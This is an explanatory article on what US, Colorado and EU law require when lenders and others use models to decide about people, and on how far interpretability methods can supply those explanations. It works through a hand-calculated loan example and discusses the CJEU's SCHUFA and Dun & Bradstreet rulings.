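# What the law requires when machines decide about people, and what interpretability research can explain

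## What counts as an explanation, and for whom

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, what premium to charge or which job applicants to interview. Many legal systems require these organisations to give some account of such decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why, and European Union law gives people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Computer scientists in the field of interpretability research, or explainable AI (XAI), produce accounts of what models compute.

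Lawyers and computer scientists often mean different things by "explanation". Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count at least five philosophical definitions of the word and adopt the one they find closest to legal usage. On that definition, an explanation is an answer to a question, spoken or unspoken, that helps someone understand what they asked about. The definition is loose, but it is useful because it draws attention to who is asking. An applicant who wants to know "why me?" and a bank supervisor who wants to know whether the model works need different answers about the same software.

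### From an application to a decision

The simplest model in common use is the scorecard, which gives points for facts about the applicant and adds them up. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the procedure in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual that dates from 2007. The typical facts it lists are income, length of employment, time at the current address and whether the applicant rents or owns. The bank compares the total with a cut-off based on how much risk it wants to take.

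An applicant's total score expresses the odds of repayment. SAS's *Intelligent Credit Scoring*, a 2017 handbook by the credit-risk consultant Naeem Siddiqi, gives a sample report in which a cut-off of 163 accepts about 70 per cent of applicants. The lender should expect 2.45 per cent of everyone above that line to turn out "bad", meaning bankrupt, delinquent, fraudulent or otherwise loss-making. The figure is 5.31 per cent in the band just above the cut-off, from 163 to 172, and only about 15.7 per cent even in the worst-scoring tenth. Most of the people this lender turns away would therefore have paid, and a refusal describes a group of similar applicants more than the person refused.

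*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the general rule. The model estimates the probability of repayment $\hat{p}(x)$ from the applicant's features $x$ (inputs such as income), and the lender approves if $\hat{p}(x) > \tau$. The threshold $\tau$ reflects how many mistaken approvals and refusals the lender will accept, which no amount of data can settle. A full explanation of a refusal therefore has to cover both the estimate and the threshold. Most explanation methods deal with the estimate and take the threshold as given.

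Lenders and insurers can produce the estimate in several ways. A generalised linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function; insurers have long set prices with such models. The version for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, write as

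$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m$$

where $p$ is the probability of default and the $\beta$s are the weights. Anyone with the weights can see what each feature adds to the sum.

Gradient-boosted trees are harder to read. The model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained boosted models on 26,064 loan applications, and one of these models has 500 trees, each up to eight questions deep. A person can follow any one tree, but following all 500 produces only a number, without anything resembling a reason.

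A neural network passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step between layers, so a single weight rarely means anything on its own. A large language model is a very large neural network trained on text to predict more text, which enables it to write. Recent credit research uses language models mainly to turn figures about another model's output into a written paragraph.

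The SAS handbook reported in 2017 that banks overwhelmingly chose logistic regression and scorecards, because such models are open, simple and easy to defend to a regulator. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, where tree-based models were the main type of AI for credit scoring and neural networks were used mostly to detect fraud. The supervisors picked those banks because they already used AI, so the workshops don't show that banks have stopped using the older models.

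### A loan small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender computes

$$\text{Score} = 660 - U + 4H - 10Q$$

where $U$ is credit utilisation (the share of available credit that the applicant has drawn, in per cent), $H$ is years of credit history and $Q$ is the number of recent inquiries, that is, requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit report. Approval needs a score of at least 600. An applicant has $U = 80$, $H = 3$ and $Q = 4$. The score is 660 − 80 + 12 − 40 = 552, which is 48 points short, and the lender refuses.

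The formula is invented, but its inputs are ordinary. *Understanding credit scores*, a classroom poster from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, covers FICO, one of the most common American credit scores. According to the poster, debt and remaining credit account for 30 per cent of the score, length of credit history for 15 per cent, and new credit, including report requests, for 10 per cent.

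This model is inherently interpretable, meaning that a person can read its full calculation, and the applicant could redo the sum by hand. Any difficulty in explaining the refusal must therefore have a cause other than opacity.

Even so, it is hard to say which input was the reason. Utilisation took off 80 points and inquiries took off 40, but one inquiry takes off ten times as many points as one percentage point of utilisation, and a longer history would also have made up the gap. The formula doesn't rank the reasons, so someone has to supply a rule for ranking them.

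Or suppose the 80 is wrong. The FDIC notes that some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, and that a scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the limit, which inflates utilisation. If the applicant's true figure were 30, the score would have been 602 and the lender would have approved the application, yet the calculation is just as easy to read with the wrong figure in it.

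### Who asks, and what for

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things a person can want from an explanation of a decision about them: to understand why the decision came out as it did, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. They add that none of the three depends on explaining the model's internal logic.

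Recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision later, is easily confused with contestability, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues separate them by their starting assumptions. Someone who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts that the refusal was right, because as things stand they probably would not repay, and looks for a change that would both lower that risk and lead to a better decision. Someone who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by time, with recourse aimed at a future decision and contestability at a past one.

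In the loan example, advice to pay down card balances is recourse. If the lender's file shows 80 when the true figure is 30, evidence of the error gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision, and advising them to pay down their balances would be close to an insult.

Regulators use explanations for a fourth purpose, supervising the model. According to Pratama and Tseng, a refused applicant gains a right to be told why, while the supervisor gains an interest in whether the stated reason is the one that actually produced the decision. Much of what supervisors examine doesn't concern any single applicant. The FDIC tells examiners to expect a bank's management to understand its scoring models thoroughly, check regularly whether actual performance matches expected performance, track how often staff override the score, and act when a model deteriorates.

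Researchers disagree about how far supervision needs explanations. Huang and Grote point out that reliability is usually established inductively, by testing the model on data it has not seen. If the people it later makes decisions about resemble the people in the test, the results are good evidence of reliability, whether or not anyone can interpret the model. But populations change, and models pick up accidental patterns in their training data. Some researchers want explanation methods to catch the resulting failures, while others reply that cleaner data and automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs would catch them more efficiently.

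In either case, experts produce the evidence that the model is reliable, and the public is entitled to assurance that this evidence exists. But when an applicant contests a decision, the burden of finding the mistake shifts to the applicant.

A court comes in later, when the parties already disagree. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023), stated reasons let the losing side frame its arguments and judge its chances before it appeals, and they leave a record for the reviewing judge. A judge also needs to connect the decision to some rule, and a list of model weights does not provide that connection.

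In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed academics and practitioners who work on AI and law several kinds of XAI output about a credit application, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The participants found the explanations hard to understand and short on information. They tended to judge whether an explanation complied with European data protection law by whether it helped the individual exercise a right. The sample was very small, but the participants had professional reasons to understand what they saw, and an ordinary borrower would be unlikely to do better.

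### One decision, the whole model, and faithfulness

An explanation can cover one decision (local) or the whole model (global). In the loan example, the formula is the global explanation and the sum 660 − 80 + 12 − 40 is the local one. The two can differ on which factors matter most. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes a model that puts half its weight on income across all applicants, while credit history decides the outcome for one applicant. Telling that person about the importance of income would describe the model accurately but would not explain the refusal.

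With a scorecard, the local explanation follows directly from the global one. This isn't true of a model made of 500 trees, so lenders turn to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's output after it has been produced. One such method is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output.

An explanation that comes from somewhere other than the model can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation may be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the output. Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness into three requirements: the explanation should include only features that influenced the output, leave out only features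 that did not, and cover the model's whole rationale. If a model discriminates, a faithful explanation shows the discrimination, so calling an explanation faithful does not endorse the model.

Pratama and Tseng give an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. They computed attributions for a credit model, gave a language model the four strongest factors for an applicant and the direction of each, and asked for two or three sentences of plain prose. In the case they audited, the text read well but said that three of the four factors raised the risk, when the attributions showed them lowering it.

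This experiment covered one audited case and used a small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues got better results from three large commercial models, which almost always reproduced a ranking of features correctly when the prompt contained it and specified a strict format. Without the ranking in the prompt, the models' own lists agreed poorly with the reference. Both experiments also test only the last step, from the attributions to the words, and not whether the attributions were true of the credit model.

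### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not answer an applicant who objects that the decision was a bad one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a distinction between an explanation, which shows how the system arrived at its prediction, and a justification, which shows why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. Legal writers use "justification" more broadly. For Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, it shows why the decision is right and just, and includes the explanation. Huang and Grote apply the word to the choice to use a model at all, across everyone it will be used to assess. In all these uses, an explanation describes how a decision came about and a justification shows why it is acceptable.

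For the refused loan, the explanation is one line of arithmetic. A justification would need three things that the formula doesn't contain: evidence that applicants below 600 default noticeably more often, a reason for drawing the line at 600 rather than 550, and an argument that it is fair to count inquiries against people.

Górski thinks consumers mostly need the justification, and argues by analogy with courts. A judge gives facts, legal provisions and a chain of argument, and isn't expected to disclose moods, hunches or neural activity. A judge who relies on an expert also can't simply report that the expert has decided. On this view, a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard, and raw weights or attribution values are not enough.

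The analogy omits the effect that having to give reasons has on the decision itself. Judges know while deciding that they will have to write their reasons down, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that this pressure is a large part of why the law demands reasons. A scoring model is under no such pressure and produces 552 whatever the letter will say. A bank that writes its justification afterwards can choose any respectable ground that fits the result. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that a rational-sounding basis for an unjustifiable decision can be used to nudge the recipient not to contest it. An applicant who gets a justification therefore still has an interest in the explanation, if only to check whether the ground in the letter played any part in the refusal.

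## Specific reasons: what a US lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. It also entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, sets out what the statement must contain, and an official commentary explains how to apply the rule to credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both texts.

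### What the notice has to contain

A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to send it. The lender can either state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to get them. If it does the latter, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and may never learn the reasons otherwise. The lender must answer a request within 30 days.

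The rules are looser in some cases. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can notify applicants orally, and a business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Two common answers are insufficient under the regulation: that the lender followed its internal standards or policies, and that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. In the loan example, the applicant scored 552 and needed 600. A letter giving only those two numbers would break the rule, because the lender must identify the factors that produced the score. The notice must therefore explain the estimate of risk, but the lender does not have to justify its choice of threshold.

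Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a score decided the application, the lender may list only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason.

The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons. The familiar figure of four comes from a remark in the commentary that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This advice is in slight tension with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. If five factors weigh about the same, a lender that lists only four has in effect decided that the fifth was not principal.

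Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgement. They must then give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. The applicant in the example failed at the scoring stage, so the lender must choose from utilisation, length of history and inquiries. If the applicant had scored 630 and a loan officer had then refused the application, the reasons would have to come from what the officer reviewed, even if the same facts had also counted towards the score. If the lender refers a borderline score to an officer who then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

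### Naming a factor without saying how it counted

Under the commentary on describing reasons, the lender need not explain "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, the notice may give the reason as "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

For the loan example, this would be a complete statement of reasons:

- Credit utilisation
- Length of credit history
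- Number of recent inquiries

It leaves out the 80 per cent figure the lender had on file, whether that figure was too high or too low, how many points the applicant lost for it, and what figure would have been good enough. Most people could guess whether each of these three factors was too high or too low. They would have more trouble with "age of automobile", the commentary's example of a reason the lender must disclose even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

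Lenders often give the direction even though the rule doesn't require it. They tend to use standard phrases known as reason codes, such as "too many recent inquiries". But the direction can be wrong, as it was for three of the factors the language model gave in the case that Pratama and Tseng audited. A bare list of factors would have avoided those false statements, but it would have hidden the worse mistake of citing factors that counted in the applicant's favour as reasons for refusal.

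Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness into three requirements. Regulation B fully imposes one of them and partly imposes another. Every factor the lender lists must really have figured in the decision, but the lender may omit factors that influenced the score if they were not principal reasons, and it need not explain the model's whole rationale. A method that produces only a correctly ordered list of inputs could therefore meet the federal standard, and a much richer account of the model would give the lender no further legal benefit.

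### Two accepted ways of choosing the reasons

That leaves the problem of ordering the factors, which the formula in the loan example could not solve on its own. The commentary does not insist on any one method, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of some group, and both select the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. In symbols, if $s_j(x_j)$ is the number of points the applicant gets for factor $j$ and $\bar{s}_j$ is the group's average for it, the applicant's loss on that factor is

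$$d_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j(x_j)$$

and the principal reasons are the factors with the largest $d_j$. The two methods differ only in the group, or baseline. One uses all applicants. The other uses applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose the average applicant has utilisation of 40 per cent, ten years of history and two inquiries, which gives a score of 640. Applicants just above the pass mark average 65 per cent, ten years and three inquiries, for a score of 605.

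| Factor | Refused applicant | All applicants | Points lost | Just above the pass mark | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 80% | 40% | 40 | 65% | 15 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 10 years | 28 | 10 years | 28 |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Total score | 552 | 640 | 88 | 605 | 53 |

When the rejected applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason for the refusal is credit utilisation. When the comparison is with applicants who were narrowly approved, the main reason is length of credit history, and utilisation is a distant second. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both comparisons, and the lender could lawfully list the reasons in either order.

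The disagreement also affects other applicants. Because only the averages change, moving from the first baseline to the second lowers everyone's utilisation loss by 25 points and inquiries loss by 10, and leaves their history loss the same. History therefore overtakes utilisation for every refused applicant whose utilisation loss exceeded their history loss by less than 25 points under the first method, including this applicant, for whom the difference was 12.

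With only three factors, the lender can list them all, so the choice of method changes at most their order. With more factors, it can also change which ones are listed. Suppose the lender also scores length of employment and time at the current address. Compared with all applicants, the applicant loses 18 points on employment and 12 on address. Compared with those just above the pass mark, the losses are 14 and 12. If the lender gives only four reasons, the first method produces utilisation, history, inquiries and employment, while the second produces history, utilisation, employment and address. The second list omits recent inquiries, so an applicant who might have stopped applying for cards gets no hint to do so.

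Comparing a refused applicant with all applicants shows why they scored below the typical one, while comparing them with applicants who were barely approved shows what separated them from people the lender accepted. The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but neither is advice on how to get approved. In the example, the second method ranks length of credit history first, which the applicant can improve only by waiting, even though cutting utilisation from 80 to 32 per cent would be enough for approval.

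The lender may also choose whether to calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. If average utilisation among all applicants was 55 per cent when the lender built the model and is 40 per cent now, the older average gives a utilisation loss of 25 points. History, with a loss of 28 points, then becomes the top reason under the first method too.

The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, without defining similarity. The two approved methods can produce different top reasons, so this standard gives lenders wide latitude. The commentary does not require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it made.

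All of this assumes that the applicant has a score on each factor, as on a scorecard. In a model of 500 decision trees, the effect of credit utilisation can depend on the length of the credit history, and the model doesn't give each factor a score that the lender can compare with an average. The lender must first construct these scores, usually with a feature attribution method such as SHAP, and must still choose a baseline.

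### A separate list for the credit score

A refused applicant may receive another list of factors in the same letter, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on credit reports. The FCRA applies when the lender relied on information from outside the application and its own files. According to the CFPB commentary, the lender must disclose that it did so. If it used a credit score in its decision, it must also disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that adversely affected the score, or up to five if the number of inquiries is one of them.

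These key factors explain the score, whereas the principal reasons under ECOA explain the lender's decision. Suppose a lender buys a score from a credit bureau and combines it with the applicant's income and employment. High utilisation may have lowered the score most, while the lender refused mostly because of income. The letter should then give utilisation as a key factor and income as a principal reason. An applicant who confuses the two lists might spend a year paying down cards and still be refused because of income.

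Under the commentary, a lender does not satisfy the ECOA requirement by disclosing the key factors or by disclosing that it obtained a credit report. If the report showed overdue debts and the lender refused the application for that reason, the notice must give the overdue debts as the reason.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

The commentary's language fits scorecards, so lenders using machine learning could wonder whether it bound them in the same way. The CFPB answered in two circulars, which state how it reads the law. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Its position, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, is that creditors who use AI or machine learning in any part of a credit decision must still provide reasons. On that view, a lender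 is not excused from complying because it cannot work out why its model refused someone.

Circular 2023-03 concerned the sample notices printed with Regulation B, which list ready-made reasons. In the text that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB said a creditor breaks the law if its reasons are so broad or vague that they obscure the real one. In an example taken from Regulation B, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", even though the sample form has "insufficient credit references". The same reasoning would apply to a lender that uses a model with hundreds of unusual inputs and ticks the nearest box on an old form.

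Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives reasons for withdrawing the whole batch of guidance. The CFPB now wants guidance only where it is necessary and lowers compliance costs, it is cutting back enforcement, and it sees no party whose reliance on the old guidance should count against withdrawal. It also claims that "in many instances" the guidance departed from the statutes, but its examples concern fees for account information and advances on wages. It does not specifically criticize either circular on adverse action notices. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", since the CFPB intended to go on reviewing the documents.

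Lenders with opaque models still have to explain rejections, because that duty did not come from the withdrawn circulars. Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons, the commentary still requires disclosure of the actual reasons, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to understand. The Bureau's argument for withdrawal supports this reading, because it relied partly on guidance being generally non-binding, which implies that the circulars had not created the duty.

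In practice, the withdrawal changes enforcement. The Bureau announced that it would not rely on the withdrawn documents during its review and would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. Other bodies can still act, and the Federal Register notice mentions the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice, the banking agencies and the states. The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that supports consumer lawyers, argues that many of the 67 withdrawn documents remain useful in litigation and explains to practitioners how to keep using them (NCLC, 2025). A court that finds the 2022 circular's reasoning persuasive can reach the same result from the regulation, though it has less reason to defer to an interpretation that the agency has abandoned.

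In November 2025 the CFPB proposed two rules to amend Regulation B. According to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2025), the first would eliminate disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices for their unequal effects without requiring proof of intent.

### What Colorado adds from 2027

A federal notice can list "credit utilisation" without revealing that the lender has the wrong figure on file. Colorado's new law is aimed more directly at that problem. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 act on AI systems, well known for its broad duties to prevent discrimination, and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

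The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or prediction, to help make decisions about people. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a decision about lending, employment, housing or certain other services. This means that the output was more than a trivial factor and also affected the outcome. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado insurance statute are largely exempt from these duties.

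That definition does not depend on complexity. The one-line formula in the loan example would qualify if it ran automatically and decided who got a loan. The same formula might not qualify in a spreadsheet that a loan officer had to analyse, because the act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

Before using such a system, the lender must give notice of it, for which a prominent public posting is enough. After an adverse outcome it has 30 days to send the consumer three things:

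- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the system played in it;
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the consumer's rights to correct data and seek human review.

Colorado's amended AI law requires a lender to supply, on request, the types, categories and sources of the data behind a refusal, and to give instructions for obtaining and correcting the personal data itself. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, summarises the law too broadly, as requiring banks to show customers all the data behind a refusal.

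In the earlier example, the applicant's file shows utilisation of 80 per cent when the true figure is 30. The federal notice would only list utilisation as a reason. Under the Colorado act, the applicant could find out where the lender got its data, ask to see the data and have the error corrected. The applicant could not demand a correction of the score of 552, because the right to correction does not cover scores, predictions or opinions. But the act also provides for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a reviewer who reran the formula with the right figure would get 602, which is a passing score.

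The federal FCRA already requires companies that supply data to credit bureaus to investigate information that a consumer disputes. Colorado also lets applicants raise errors with the lender that made the decision, including errors in data from other sources, and seek reconsideration of the decision.

Under the act, the human reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must "not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but this need not include the source code or model weights. However, the act does not expressly list those factors among the things the consumer receives.

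The Colorado Attorney General (2026), who had to write rules to fill in the act's details, published a draft in August. As the law firm Ogletree describes it, the draft would require a company to tell the consumer the principal reasons for an adverse outcome "with specificity". According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an employer whose vendor could not produce the principal reasons for an individual output would be unable to use the tool for employment decisions in Colorado. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular took a similar position on credit. The requirement appears in the draft but not in the act, so its force depends on the wording of the final rules.

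Lenders objected mainly to the scope. AFSA, a trade association for consumer lenders, warned in its comment letter (AFSA 2026) that one proposed reading of "materially influences" would cover almost every model output in a credit decision, even where other factors had decided the outcome. Lenders often use a model's score alongside fixed policy rules, and AFSA wanted the regulation to recognise those rules as independent grounds. The complaint has some basis where a policy rule would have led to the refusal anyway, but it is weaker where the score and the rule use the same data, because an error in the data would affect both.

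The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October and has since adopted final rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules expressly cover both activities, so the law applies to decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications. The rules also specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

Colorado lets a lender satisfy the state's disclosure rules with its ECOA notice, plus an FCRA notice where one applies, provided that the notice includes what the state requires. A standard federal notice would not be enough, because it need not mention the automated system or the rights to correction and review, but the lender can add a short statement about these. The lender may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the consumer that it is withholding something.

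Consumers cannot sue under the act; only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to cure a violation where a cure is possible, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The office may not have the staff to pursue much else at first. The legislature gave it $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time post.

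## Meaningful information about the logic: European rights over automated decisions

A US lender must give its reasons to the people it refuses, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The best-known European right covers only decisions that machines make on their own. It comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018 and binds employers, insurers and public bodies as well as lenders. The GDPR calls an organisation that decides how to use personal data a "controller".

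Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

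Three other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and to know the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. The controller must provide this information "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22, so the duty may extend to other decisions. The controller must normally answer an Article 15 request within a month and free of charge.

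None of these articles mentions an explanation. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, repeats the three safeguards from Article 22 and adds a right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the right to explanation in the recital was not legally binding. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single decision, which a controller can do only after the decision has been made.

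Their first argument came from the drafting history. The European Parliament's version had put the right to an explanation in the binding text, and the negotiators moved it to the preamble, so its absence from Article 22 looked deliberate. Their second argument was about timing. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 can apply after a decision, but it uses the same wording, and "envisaged" consequences are future ones. They concluded that the GDPR gave people only a right to be informed about the system in general.

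On this reading, the lender in the loan example could tell the refused applicant that it scores applicants on utilisation, credit history and inquiries, and refuses those with low totals. It would not have to explain how this applicant came to score 552.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that it mattered little whether the articles used the word "explanation". In their view, the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that person needs enough of it to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a full account of the system, together with the applicant's data, is enough to determine the result.

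This last point holds for the one-line loan formula, but for a model with 500 trees it holds only in the sense that a computer could work out the answer, which doesn't help the applicant. A worse problem with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's reading of Article 15 was that someone who asked after a refusal would learn no more than they could have learned before applying.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

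The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, first had to decide who must provide the information. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to lenders and other businesses, which then make their own decisions.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the personal data it held and to delete data that OQ believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the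 CJEU.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

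The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as having made a decision, only the lender would have to provide information about the logic, and it would generally not have that information. SCHUFA, which did have it, would have no duty to provide it.

The judgment also means that a credit bureau whose scores count as decisions needs one of the three exceptions, because the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The obvious candidate was a provision of German law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

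Suppose a credit bureau calculated the score of 552 in the loan example for a lender that refuses nearly everyone below 600. The applicant could then ask the bureau to explain the score. If the lender's staff instead approved a third of the people below 600 after looking at their bank statements, it would be much harder to say whether the lender drew "strongly" on the score, and the judgment sets no numerical threshold. Colorado's "materially influences" test probably covers many cases that fall outside Article 22.

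### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must convey

Fourteen months later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient.

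The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

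The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. The Vienna administrative court, which heard her challenge to the city's refusal, saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the operator's decision.

That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert's list had four items:

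- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

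In its ruling of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the CJEU began by comparing translations of "meaningful information about the logic". In some languages the word for "meaningful" suggests that the information is useful or relevant, in others that it is important, and in English and German it can also suggest that it is easy to understand. The Court treated these senses as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "logic" that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both words in its standard.

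The Court's argument from purpose carries more weight. People have a right to information about an automated decision mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court found support in Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15 gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and its result.

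This vindicates Selbst and Powles on the main question. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were still right that Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards. The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, so people who want their own result explained have to ask.

#### Neither the formula nor every step

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A controller cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it.

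A lender with a 500-tree model therefore can't just send the applicant the trees, or refuse to explain the decision because there are so many. It has to send a much shorter account that is still true of the calculation. Any such account leaves something out, and the Court gave no test for how much a controller may omit. It required only that people should be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is not binding.

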